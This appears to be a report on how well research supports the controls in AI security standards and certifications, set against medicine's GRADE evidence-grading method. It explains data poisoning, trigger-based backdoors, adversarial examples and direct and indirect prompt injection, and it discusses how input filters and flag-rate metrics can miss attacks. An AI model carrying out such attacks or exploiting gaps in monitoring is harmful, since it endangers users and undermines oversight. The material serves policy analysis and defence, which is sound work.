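# Grading the evidence behind recommended controls in AI security standards and certifications

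## What AI security standards and certifications claim, and what evidence they ask for

AI security standards list measures for protecting AI systems against people who try to manipulate them, steal them or turn them against their users. Government agencies, industry associations and international standards bodies have published many of these standards since 2023. Companies use the standards to plan their defences, set terms for suppliers and satisfy regulators, and some pay an outside auditor to certify that they comply.

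Listing a measure in a standard implies that it works, though this is rarely stated. Research on attacks and defences supports some of these implied claims, contradicts others and has left many untested, but a reader of a standard usually cannot tell which claims are supported. Medical treatment guidelines had the same problem, and medicine addressed it with evidence grading, in which guideline panels rate how well the research supports a recommendation and print the rating next to it. The most widely used grading method, GRADE, dates from the early 2000s. No similar method is in common use in AI security.

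### Controls, standards and certificates

In security, a *control* is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure. It can be technical, like a program that screens the messages users send to a chatbot, or organisational, like a rule that two people approve every change to a training dataset. A *standard* sets out controls, or ways of managing them, in wording that many organisations can adopt and an outsider can check. A *certification* is an outsider's formal statement, after such a check, that somebody or something meets the standard.

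The meaning of a certificate depends on who or what holds it. An organisation certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard for information security, has shown an auditor that it manages its security risks systematically, by keeping a register of them, assigning responsibility for them and reviewing its decisions. The certificate covers that management system, not the chatbot the organisation sells. A product certificate covers the version of the chatbot that the assessors examined, but the developer may retrain or replace the underlying model a month later. A personal certificate, such as the CISSP for security specialists, shows among other things that its holder passed an examination. Buyers who see "certified" on a supplier's website can easily confuse these types of certificate.

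### Four attacks

In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds malicious material to a model's training data before the model goes into use. An attacker who wants lasting influence can use poisoning to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code until a request contains a certain phrase, and then write code with a security hole. Ordinary testing tends to miss this because the testers do not know the phrase.

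Attackers can also attack a finished model through its inputs. An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make the model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes cases in which image classifiers mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs and security systems misidentified people wearing glasses. In *prompt injection*, which works on language models, the attacker writes text that overrides the developer's instructions. The attacker can type this text into the chat (direct injection) or hide it in a web page or email that the model later reads on someone else's behalf (indirect injection). Indirect injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent that can send messages, move files or make payments.

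A control against one of these attacks may do nothing about another. For example, a filter on incoming messages does not check the training data. Standards can obscure this difference by using one term for both kinds of attack. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), European standard EN 304 223, defines an adversarial attack as manipulation through specially crafted inputs, but also classes data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. A supplier who promises protection "against adversarial attacks" could therefore mean a filter on user messages, a check on training data, or both.

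### A filter that is there and a filter that works

Suppose a bank puts a filter in front of its customer chatbot to catch prompt injection. An auditor can read the bank's policy on the filter, check its configuration, watch it run and find log entries for the messages it blocked. This is all *implementation evidence*, which shows that the bank has the control in place and operates it. It doesn't show what share of injection attempts get through.

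To learn whether the filter on the bank's chatbot works, somebody has to attack the chatbot and count the successes. Suppose testers send 100 injection attempts with the filter off, and 60 succeed. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wants, is 60%. The testers then switch the filter on and send the same 100 attempts again. If 57 succeed, the filter does almost nothing. If 4 succeed, it stops most of these attacks, though perhaps not the ones a different attacker would write. The auditor's file of policies, settings and logs could look the same in both cases. Testing of this kind can provide *effectiveness evidence*, which is evidence that a control, once in place, reduces successful attacks or their harm.

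Implementation evidence still matters, because auditors do find filters that were bought and never switched on. But it shows only whether the control is in place, not whether it works. Before standards bodies require a filter of every bank, they need to know whether such filters reduce attacks in general, and for that they depend on published research. The bank needs to know whether its own filter reduces attacks on its own chatbot, which a local test can show. A good local test does not make up for a lack of research behind the requirement, since every other organisation that follows the standard still has to pay for the control and may relax other defences as a result.

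### What auditors check under the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, maintains the AI Controls Matrix, a long catalogue of controls for AI systems. Version 1.1 comes with a separate set of instructions for auditors for each role in the supply chain. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, released on 22 June 2026, covers companies that develop and train models.

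Control AIS-09, on input validation, is the bank's filter under another name. Model providers have to validate, filter, modify or block hostile input, and an auditor works through six steps to see whether they do:

1. The auditor checks that the provider has defined and documented its filtering processes, and that the documentation is accurate.
2. The auditor verifies that technical mechanisms are in place and cover a range of prompt attacks, including attacks in other languages and in media other than text.
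3. The auditor makes sure that the provider regularly holds red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker.
4. The auditor examines whether the provider wrote up the findings and improved its filter in response.
5. The auditor looks for metrics with which the provider monitors how effective the filter remains.
6. The auditor confirms that the provider periodically reassesses and updates it.

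The first two steps yield implementation evidence. The later steps address effect only indirectly, by having the auditor confirm that the provider tests its filter and acts on the results. Much of the rest of the document consists of simpler paperwork checks. For the audit policy control, auditors confirm that policies exist and have version numbers, identify who signed them, look for training records and check the date of the last review.

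The guidelines do include checks on whether controls work. Under AIS-05, on security testing, auditors ensure that adversarial testing takes place and that the provider properly mitigates what it finds. Under I&S-09, on network defence, they check that the provider routinely tests its defences against current threats. When an earlier audit has led a provider to fix a model, they verify that the provider tested the model again, under adversarial conditions where applicable. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the companion document for companies that buy AI services, similarly has auditors confirm whether the customer tests for prompt injection or misuse and keeps evidence such as test reports, checklists or scripts.

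The six audit steps for AIS-09 don't specify what result a filter must achieve. They contain no attack success rate above which a filter fails, no minimum set of attacks, and no rule on how much the red team should know about the filter. Suppose that in their latest exercises, 3% of attacks got past one provider's filter and 40% got past another's. If both providers wrote up the findings, opened tickets, adjusted the filter and put a chart on a dashboard, an auditor could tick all six steps for both. An auditor could still object to the 40%, and the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement because the technology moves quickly. A fixed list of attacks would be out of date within months, which is a fair reason not to print one. But relying on judgement means that two auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same 40%.

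The guidelines' example metrics include an "adversarial flag rate", which measures how often the system marks an input as hostile but not how many attacks it misses. If 1,000 hostile messages arrive in a week and the filter flags 400, the operator sees only those 400, and the other 600 look like ordinary traffic. A rising flag rate may mean a better filter, more attacks or more false alarms, and distinguishing these requires a test with a known number of attacks.

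Occasionally the auditor observes an outcome directly rather than reviewing a policy. Control LOG-08 concerns the removal of sensitive data from logs. For customers who have opted in, the auditor opens the logs and verifies that they contain only permitted information. However, if the company does not allow outsiders to read its logs, the auditor may cite that policy and skip the step. The auditor may also use logs from a test environment instead.

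### The main documents in late 2026

The documents that companies encounter most often differ considerably in how binding they are and in how much of the underlying research they show. The one closest to the research is the least binding.

The final 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* is a taxonomy that sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of its attack chapters include a section on mitigations. Vassilev and colleagues compiled it from an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, and it has more than 300 numbered references. They also describe the limitations of widely used mitigations, so that organisations do not expect too much of them, and give separate sections to trade-offs between security and other qualities and to theoretical limits on how robust a model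 can be. Describing defences together with their known weaknesses helps readers make better decisions, and few documents in this field offer as much. However, the taxonomy does not rate the strength of the evidence for each mitigation, so it can present a technique that has survived years of attacks in the same way as one supported by a single favourable paper. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary, and it creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence for those who follow it.

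On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft successor to the 2025 edition under a new number, SP 2400-102 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), and it is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST's notice (2026), the draft is again based on a literature review and concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, with a new index for them. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". The 2025 edition remains the final text until NIST finishes the draft.

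The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to AI threats and controls. Volunteers revise it continually under OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common flaws in web software. Like the NIST taxonomy, the guide lists further training and pruning as ways to weaken a backdoor. Its entries often link to research papers, and some describe a control's limits, but it has no scale for the strength of the evidence. The guide has no legal force, but it has more influence than its status suggests because its contributors also feed material into the work on international and European standards.

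ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. Its stated aim is to inform organisations about the consequences of these threats and how to detect and mitigate them. Because it is guidance, companies are not certified against it as they are against ISO/IEC 27001, although customers may well write it into contracts. The consultancy IsecT, in its summary *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), counts at least a dozen threats, each with about a page of advice on what the attack is, what it can do, and how to detect and mitigate it. The standard's reference list includes academic research, and one clause covers how mitigations interact, which many guides omit. A page per threat leaves little room for weighing studies against each other, and none of the clause headings suggests that the standard rates evidence.

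ETSI, one of the three official European standards organisations, used firmer language in EN 304 223. It adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Most of the provisions under its 13 principles, which run from secure design to disposal, use "shall", the word that marks a requirement in standards. The standard is not law, and its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation behind it. The reasons to follow it are commercial. The AI Standards Hub, a British programme, expects organisations to refer to it in procurement and supplier requirements, and expects it to make audit evidence easier to produce.

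EN 304 223 lists 25 references, all of them informative, which means that conforming to the standard does not require following them. They include the EU's AI Act, ISO standards, government guidance, company frameworks from Google, Cisco and Amazon, and a software package from Nvidia. None is an experiment on a defence. ETSI cites references at the head of each principle rather than beside individual provisions, so a reader cannot trace a given "shall" to a source. The OWASP AI Exchange is cited under each of the first six principles. The NIST taxonomy, the entry that would lead most directly to studies, is cited under one of those six. ETSI cites its 2023 edition, although the 2025 edition had been out for about nine months when ETSI adopted the text.

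Some of those provisions make strong claims about effect. Developers and operators shall ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Developers who give outside customers programmatic access to a model shall apply controls that mitigate attacks by that route, such as rate limits. The stated reason is that rate limits hamper attackers who want to reverse-engineer the model or poison it rapidly. That may well be right, but it is a testable causal claim, and the provision cites no study to support it. Elsewhere ETSI is more candid than most standards bodies, and one provision reminds readers that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls. In its public announcement, however, ETSI (2026) quoted Scott Cadzow, chair of the responsible committee, as saying that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. A manager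 who reads only the announcement will get the wrong idea of the remaining risk.

The document with the greatest potential legal force, prEN 18282, is still a draft. European standards bodies are writing this set of cybersecurity specifications for high-risk AI systems to help companies meet the AI Act. Under the "presumption of conformity", once the European Commission has accepted a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it counts as meeting the matching part of the law unless somebody shows otherwise. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the same purpose for a related draft on quality management. The public enquiry on prEN 18282 ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's notice, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

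DIN (2026), the German standards body, summarises the draft's scope as providing objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a given security goal. Read literally, this covers whether a control is effective as well as whether it is present. The strength of the evidence will depend largely on whether the criteria require measured results against attackers or a documented argument that the solution is adequate. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for AI standards under which a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the usual final vote, and comments from the enquiry go into the next version. Even if a researcher correctly pointed out in June that a required control fails against a known attack, the requirement could still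 be published and remain until the revision.

HITRUST, an American organisation whose certificates are common among suppliers to hospitals and health insurers, sells certification itself. In late 2024 it added an AI security assessment to its existing ones, with requirements that draw on NIST, ISO and OWASP material. The pressure to comply is again commercial, since customers can make the certificate a condition of doing business. Assessors score how fully an organisation has put each requirement into practice. In the most thorough version they also score written policies and procedures, and can optionally score how the organisation measures and manages each control's performance. Unlike most certifiers, HITRUST publishes a figure about outcomes. According to its annual reports, fewer than 1% of certified environments report a breach in a year. This figure is hard to interpret because organisations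 that seek a demanding certificate probably differ from those that do not, and because the count depends on what certified organisations report. It also covers the whole certificate, so it cannot be used to tell whether any particular AI control contributed. HITRUST does not publish a rating of the evidence for individual AI requirements.

These documents also borrow from one another. ETSI cites OWASP and NIST, HITRUST draws on both, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces EN 304 223 back to British and American government guidance and to a British code of practice. When five of them recommend the same control, they may have each read the research independently, or four may have copied the fifth. Anyone grading the evidence therefore has to trace each recommendation's citations back to an experiment before counting it as support.

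### The 2025 audit of three frameworks

Researchers have audited AI standards before, but to answer a different question from this report's. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines, line by line, three texts that organisations use as security guides: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each text independently between May 2023 and May 2024, and four industry experts checked the findings.

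The readers found 136 "security concerns", meaning recommendations or policies that could weaken security if an organisation carried them out as written. They sorted the concerns by root cause, such as an ambiguous specification, a process without enough detail, or a control that nobody could enforce as worded. Each concern received a risk score based on judgements of its likelihood (1 to 5) and severity (1 to 4). One of several indices calculated from these scores, the root cause vulnerability score, is the share of the total risk score that comes from a single cause. For ALTAI, under-defined processes accounted for 0.33. By the study's measures, the NIST framework left 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the ICO toolkit left 80.00% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

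The decimals suggest more precision than the method supports, because likelihood and severity were the readers' estimates, not counts of incidents. The reported agreement between readers is high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement), but people with similar training can agree and be wrong. The study also acknowledges that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI had other purposes, data protection and trustworthy AI, so part of what it measures is a mismatch between these texts and how organisations use them. It is still useful, because vague requirements are a real problem for auditors, who cannot check a control that nobody has defined.

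But the study scores gaps in the standards, not the evidence for the controls they require. A requirement can be specific, complete and enforceable and still have no effect on attackers. For example, a clause could require developers to retrain every downloaded model on 5,000 clean examples before use and keep a record of the run. Five careful readers looking for ambiguity or missing detail might well pass it because it specifies who does what, when and how much, even if the retraining removes no backdoors.

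## How GRADE rates medical evidence and separates it from advice

A medical guideline can be as exact as that retraining clause, specifying the drug, dose and schedule, and still recommend a treatment that does nothing. Grading was meant to address this, but by 2000 the panels that write guidelines used so many grading systems that the grades themselves caused confusion. Many systems also combined two judgements in a single grade, so a doctor who saw "grade B" next to a treatment could not tell whether the trials were poor or whether they were good but the panel thought many patients would sensibly refuse the treatment.

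*What is GRADE?*, by the GRADE Working Group, traces the method to an informal collaboration that began in 2000 to deal with these faults. GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, and more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) says the method's defining feature is that it separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. A panel rates the certainty first, then decides how strongly to recommend, and publishes both judgements.

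*GRADE guidelines 1* (Guyatt, Oxman, Akl et al., 2011) opened a long series of articles that set out the method in detail. Later guidance appeared in several journals, and some of it went out of date. In 2025 a group of GRADE methodologists published a seven-part simplification in the BMJ, beginning with *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025). Core GRADE covers the most common case, comparing one treatment with one alternative, and gives more numerical thresholds than most earlier guidance. The GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed it.

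### The question and the outcomes

Panels begin with a four-part question, known as PICO, that specifies the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Each part can change the answer. A panel on drugs that prevent blood clots could ask about people who have had a minor stroke or about everyone with diseased arteries, and about low-dose aspirin or the whole class of drugs. Schünemann and colleagues advise panels to define the population and treatment narrowly enough that a similar effect throughout is biologically plausible. They also want panels to name the comparison, because evidence that a drug is better than nothing doesn't show that it is better than the usual drug.

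The panel then lists the outcomes that matter to patients, including harms, and can score each from 1 to 9. Outcomes scored 7 to 9 are critical to the decision, those scored 4 to 6 are important, and the panel usually leaves out the rest. For a strain of flu that kills up to half of those infected, for example, death matters far more than nausea when choosing a drug.

Panels should make this list before they look at the results, and should choose outcomes for their importance, whether or not anyone has measured them. If no trial measured a critical outcome, its row in the evidence table stays empty so readers can see the gap. Panels may revise the scores after they see the evidence, since a review can reveal an unexpected serious side effect.

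### Certainty

For each outcome, reviewers search systematically for all relevant studies and, where they can, combine the results into one estimate (meta-analysis). They rate the certainty of each outcome's evidence as a whole, so the evidence on one treatment can be rated high for survival and low for quality of life.

GRADE has four levels. The definitions below are the standard ones, as reprinted in *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, a protocol for dietary guidelines. The matching phrases come from *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

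| Certainty | What the raters believe | How they word a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different from the estimate | The treatment may have an important benefit |
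| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate | We are very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

The Working Group now defines certainty a little differently, as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Hultcrantz, Schunemann and colleagues (2025) report that this definition has proved useful for rating and explaining results. The threshold can be zero, in which case the question is whether the treatment has any effect. Or it can be the *minimal important difference*, the smallest change that patients would care about.

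The threshold raters choose can change the rating. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, the combined trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range within which the true effect plausibly lies) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Raters who ask whether steroids save any lives can be confident, because the whole range shows fewer deaths. If they regard 10 deaths per 1,000 as the smallest important difference, they lower the rating because part of the range is below 10. They would not lower it for a threshold of 5, because the whole range is above 5.

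The starting level depends on the study design. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Observational studies compare people who happened to receive the treatment with people who did not. Their evidence starts at low because the groups may also differ in age, wealth or health. This problem is called *confounding*, and statistical adjustment is never certain to remove it. Studies with no comparison group almost always end at very low.

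As an exception, a study without a control group can give a trustworthy estimate of a harm that hardly ever happens without the treatment. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a database of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Within 30 days, about 1.64 per 1,000 were in hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Both events are rare in people who have not had the examination.

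### Five reasons to lower a rating

Each of the following problems usually costs a body of evidence one level, and the more serious cases cost two.

*Risk of bias* means that flaws in how the studies were designed or run may have pushed the results in one direction. Common flaws are letting staff foresee which group the next patient will join, letting patients or assessors know who received the treatment, and losing track of participants. Reviewers class each study as low or high risk and check how much weight each class carries in the combined estimate. If high-risk studies carry more than about 55% or 65% of the weight, Guyatt and colleagues would normally lower the rating.

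If the studies with a low risk of bias carry enough weight to be used alone, reviewers compare their results with those of the high-risk studies. In trials of steroids for pneumonia, the low-risk studies found that patients went home 1.00 day sooner, and the high-risk studies found 4.41 days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. If the two sets of results had agreed, the reviewers could have used all of the trials without lowering the rating, because a flaw that could bias a result does not always do so.

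*Inconsistency* is unexplained variation between studies. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) tells raters to check how far apart the estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and whether the studies fall on the same side of the threshold. The I² statistic is the percentage of the variation that chance does not account for. Values below 30% seldom point to a serious problem, but high values can mislead. In 13 trials of anaesthetic injections around the knee after surgery, I² was about 95%, yet 12 of the trials favoured the injections. Raters could be sure that the injections relieved some pain, but less sure that the relief was large enough to matter, because five trials showed less than a 10-millimetre improvement on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the example's threshold for an important change.

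Sometimes the variation has an explanation, such as a drug working only in older patients. Reviewers can then rate each group separately if they wrote down their hypotheses beforehand and tested only a few, because anyone who tests enough subgroups will find one that differs by chance.

*Indirectness* is a mismatch between the question the panel asked and the one the studies answered. It can affect any of the four parts of PICO. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a mismatch that appeared after the trials had finished. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread. The drugs were much less effective at neutralising it in laboratory tests, and nobody had run trials in patients infected with the new variants. The WHO panel judged the earlier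 trials to be very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. The trials were as well conducted as before, but the virus had changed, much as attackers change their methods once they know of a defence.

Another common mismatch is the use of a *surrogate outcome*, which is easy to measure and stands in for what patients care about. Early studies of drugs for kidney failure measured calcium and phosphate in the blood, although patients care about fractures and heart attacks. This difference justifies lowering the evidence rating by two levels. Bone density is a closer substitute for fractures, so using it may justify a reduction of only one level.

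The comparison can also be flawed. Eight trials compared newer antipsychotic drugs with an older one, haloperidol, at a fixed dose of 20 mg a day, far above the recommended amount. This made the newer drugs' side effects look milder than they would have against a normal dose.

*Imprecision* means that the studies were too small, or the events too rare, to estimate the effect precisely. Raters lower the rating one level if the confidence interval crosses their threshold, and usually two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In a comparison of reduced and standard steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the lower dose led to an estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. Taking 10 deaths per 1,000 as the smallest important difference, Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating two levels, to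 low, even if the trials had no other fault.

Even when the interval does not cross the threshold, a very large effect can be misleading, because large effects in early trials often shrink or vanish when others repeat the work. If a treatment appears to cut the risk by more than 40%, or perhaps 30%, raters compare the total number of patients with the *optimal information size*, the number that one well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. If the total is smaller, they lower the rating.

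*Publication bias* arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A well-known example involves 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as if they were positive. Anyone reading only the journals would have found 48 favourable trials and 3 unfavourable ones.

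Raters can rarely prove that studies are missing. When they have at least ten studies, they can plot each study's effect against its size and look for a gap where small, unfavourable studies ought to be. Guyatt and colleagues also advise suspicion when all the studies are small and companies with a stake in the result paid for most of them.

### Three reasons to raise it

Observational evidence can also gain levels if the studies are rigorous and have not already lost a level for bias. The most common reason is a *large effect*. Raters consider going up one level when the treatment more than doubles or halves the risk (a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5), and two levels when the relative risk is above 5 or below 0.2. Hidden differences between the groups rarely produce effects that large. For instance, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their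 fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which is enough to raise the rating by one level.

A *dose-response gradient*, where more of the treatment comes with more of the effect, also strengthens the case for cause and effect, but it can be misleading. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee developed pancreatic cancer more often. The real cause was smoking, and heavy smokers also drank more coffee.

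The remaining reason is *confounding that works against the effect*. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* explains that when every plausible bias would have shrunk an effect and the effect appears anyway, the true effect is probably at least as large as the estimate. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still outlive the rest, the drug probably works better than the figures suggest. The Working Group keeps this reason on its list, but Guyatt and colleagues leave it out of Core GRADE.

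### From trial results to a rating: nortriptyline for smokers

Guyatt and colleagues reproduce a rating that shows how the deductions add up. Reviewers asked whether adding the antidepressant nortriptyline to nicotine replacement helps smokers quit. In one of the trials, researchers randomly assigned 901 adults at a stop-smoking service to nortriptyline or a placebo. A year after their quit date, 11% of the nortriptyline group had stopped smoking, compared with 9% of the placebo group. Only 59% of the nortriptyline group and 56% of the placebo group were still taking their pills four weeks after the quit date.

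The reviewers combined this trial with others in which many people had also stopped taking the drug. The pooled relative risk was 1.29 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.72), meaning people on nortriptyline were 29% more likely to quit smoking. Panels need absolute numbers, which they get by applying the relative risk to a baseline quit rate. If 90 in 1,000 smokers would quit on nicotine replacement alone, as in the trial's placebo group, nortriptyline adds about 26 quitters per 1,000, with an interval from 3 fewer to 65 more.

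| Step | Evidence | Rating after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias | No deduction | High |
| Inconsistency | No deduction | High |
| Indirectness | Many participants stopped taking the drug, so the trials say little about people who keep taking it | Moderate |
| Imprecision | The interval runs from slightly fewer quitters to many more, and so includes no effect | Low |
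| Publication bias | No deduction | Low |

The reviewers concluded that nortriptyline "may increase" smoking cessation, the phrase that goes with low certainty.

The deduction for indirectness depends on the question. A smoker wants to know what happens to people who take the pills. A health service deciding whether to fund them wants to know what happens when it offers them to ordinary smokers, many of whom will stop taking them after a few weeks. For the health service, the trials may be direct evidence. Without the deduction, the same data would be rated moderate and the wording would change to "likely". A security standard involves the same choice, between a filter that staff maintain properly and the filter as most companies will run it.

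A full evidence table would also have rows for side effects and other outcomes. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, allows up to seven outcomes per table. When panels need a single overall rating, they usually take the lowest rating among the critical outcomes, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. So excellent evidence that a drug prevents strokes will not produce a high overall rating if nobody knows how often the drug causes fatal bleeding.

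### Strong and conditional recommendations

A GRADE recommendation is for or against a treatment, and is either strong or conditional. According to *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines*, a strong recommendation should apply to all or almost all patients, so doctors need not go through the evidence with each one. A conditional recommendation is used when benefits and harms are more closely balanced and the right choice varies from patient to patient. GRADE also calls conditional recommendations "weak", but some panels avoid the word because readers confuse a weak recommendation with weak evidence.

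The strength of a recommendation depends mainly on four factors: the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, patients' values and preferences, and cost. Panels also consider whether the treatment is feasible, fair and acceptable to those affected. Because certainty is only one factor, excellent evidence can lead to cautious advice. Good trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average in one form of advanced lung cancer. The chemotherapy also makes patients ill, and some would rather not have it. Schünemann and colleagues say a panel may reasonably make only a weak recommendation in this case, despite the high certainty of the evidence.

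Weak evidence limits a panel's recommendations more often than strong evidence dictates them. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, with rare exceptions. One is rapid antibiotics for severe infection, which no randomised trial has compared with waiting.

### Do different raters agree?

Two panels can follow every step above and still disagree, since most steps call for judgement. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa and colleagues, 2013) measured how closely raters agree. After two training exercises, research-methods students and members of the GRADE Working Group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then using GRADE. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on the first impressions was 0.31 among the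 students and 0.27 among the members. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 and 0.72.

That is a large improvement, although two competent people could still easily reach different levels. Randomly chosen pairs of raters then discussed the evidence and submitted joint ratings, but this did not improve agreement further. Mustafa and colleagues concluded that two trained people working separately are enough. However, the participants had just been trained, and many belonged to the group that developed GRADE, so members of an ordinary panel may agree less.

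Some of the disagreement comes from choices that GRADE leaves open. Reviewers of stomach-protecting drugs in intensive care counted a trial as high risk if it had a single serious flaw. Reviewers of studies on red meat required two flaws, and reviewers of studies on antipsychotics and bone fractures required three. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable, but admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias. They ask reviewers to state and justify their rule.

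The developers don't want raters to follow the rules mechanically, either. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of questions and answers, tells raters that if their intuition and their GRADE rating disagree, they have misjudged the rating, because it should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people making it. This guards against absurd results from a checklist, but it also lets a rater with a strong prior opinion reach the level they already wanted. The *GRADE Handbook* responds that the method is meant to put judgement on paper where others can dispute it, not to remove it. An outsider who disagrees with the nortriptyline rating, for example, can see that the argument is about pill-taking and the width of an interval.

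### Do the ratings predict which findings last?

Agreement between raters matters little if the ratings are inaccurate. If they are accurate, results rated high should change less than results rated low as new studies come in. Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*. They prepared 160 documents presenting evidence of varying quality on outcomes for which Cochrane reviews had rated the evidence high. Professional reviewers graded the documents without relying on the Cochrane results, and the researchers checked whether each estimate matched the corresponding result.

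The grades were poor predictors of which estimates would hold up. Estimates with high grades held up less often than expected, and those with low grades held up more often. The concordance index, which is the chance that an estimate that held up had a better grade than one that did not, was between 0.56 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

The study is a limited test of GRADE. The reviewers used a version of the method adapted by American evidence centres, and every question came from the minority that researchers had eventually answered well. A low rating also warns only that an estimate may be wrong, so a low-rated estimate can still turn out right. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, because the standard definitions of the four levels describe how far the truth is likely to lie from the estimate. The evidence that GRADE ratings work as forecasts is weak, so it is safer to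 use them as organised accounts of what is wrong with a body of evidence.

### Complex interventions

GRADE is easiest to apply to a pill, which is the same in every hospital and can be compared with a dummy pill. A *complex intervention* has several interacting parts and depends on who delivers it, such as a school health programme, a change in how a clinic is run, or cardiac rehabilitation, which combines exercise, advice and support after a heart attack. Researchers often cannot randomise such programmes or hide from participants which group they are in, so the evidence may start with a "low" rating or lose a level for bias. Movsisyan and colleagues (2016) compared ratings in reviews of complex and simple interventions, and put their main finding in the title: *Outcomes in systematic reviews of complex interventions never reached "high" GRADE ratings*.

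Critics conclude that GRADE penalises whole fields for lacking studies that nobody could have run. Its defenders can answer that the uncertainty is real whatever its cause, and that simple treatments seldom get the highest rating either. *High quality of the evidence for medical and other health-related interventions* (2016), a survey of Cochrane reviews from January 2013 to June 2014, found that high-quality evidence was uncommon across medicine. But if nearly all the evidence in a field is rated low or very low, the ratings don't help anyone choose between options.

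Guyatt and colleagues also treat an inadequate description of an intervention as a reason to lower the rating for indirectness. Published trials of cardiac rehabilitation, for example, gave so little detail that hospitals ended up running programmes substantially different from the ones that had worked. Many security controls, such as red-teaming exercises and incident-response plans, are more like rehabilitation programmes than pills.

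### Use outside medicine

The Working Group hopes that other sectors, including education and justice, will use its methods, but it discourages "modified GRADE approaches". It lists minimum requirements for claiming to have used GRADE, including considering all eight reasons for lowering or raising a rating. A field that needs different starting levels or reasons can still borrow the structure, but should give the result its own name.

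The adaptation of GRADE closest to bedside medicine is for animal experiments. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* (2018) applies the method to preclinical studies, where indirectness is a concern from the outset because the subjects are never the patients the treatment is meant for. Software engineering is closer to security. In *Empirical studies of agile software development*, Dybå and Dingsøyr (2008) used GRADE to assess research on agile methods, where teams build software in short cycles and revise their plans as they go. They found 36 empirical studies and rated the strength of the evidence very low, when companies around the world had already adopted the methods.

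## What reversed guidelines in medicine and computer security show

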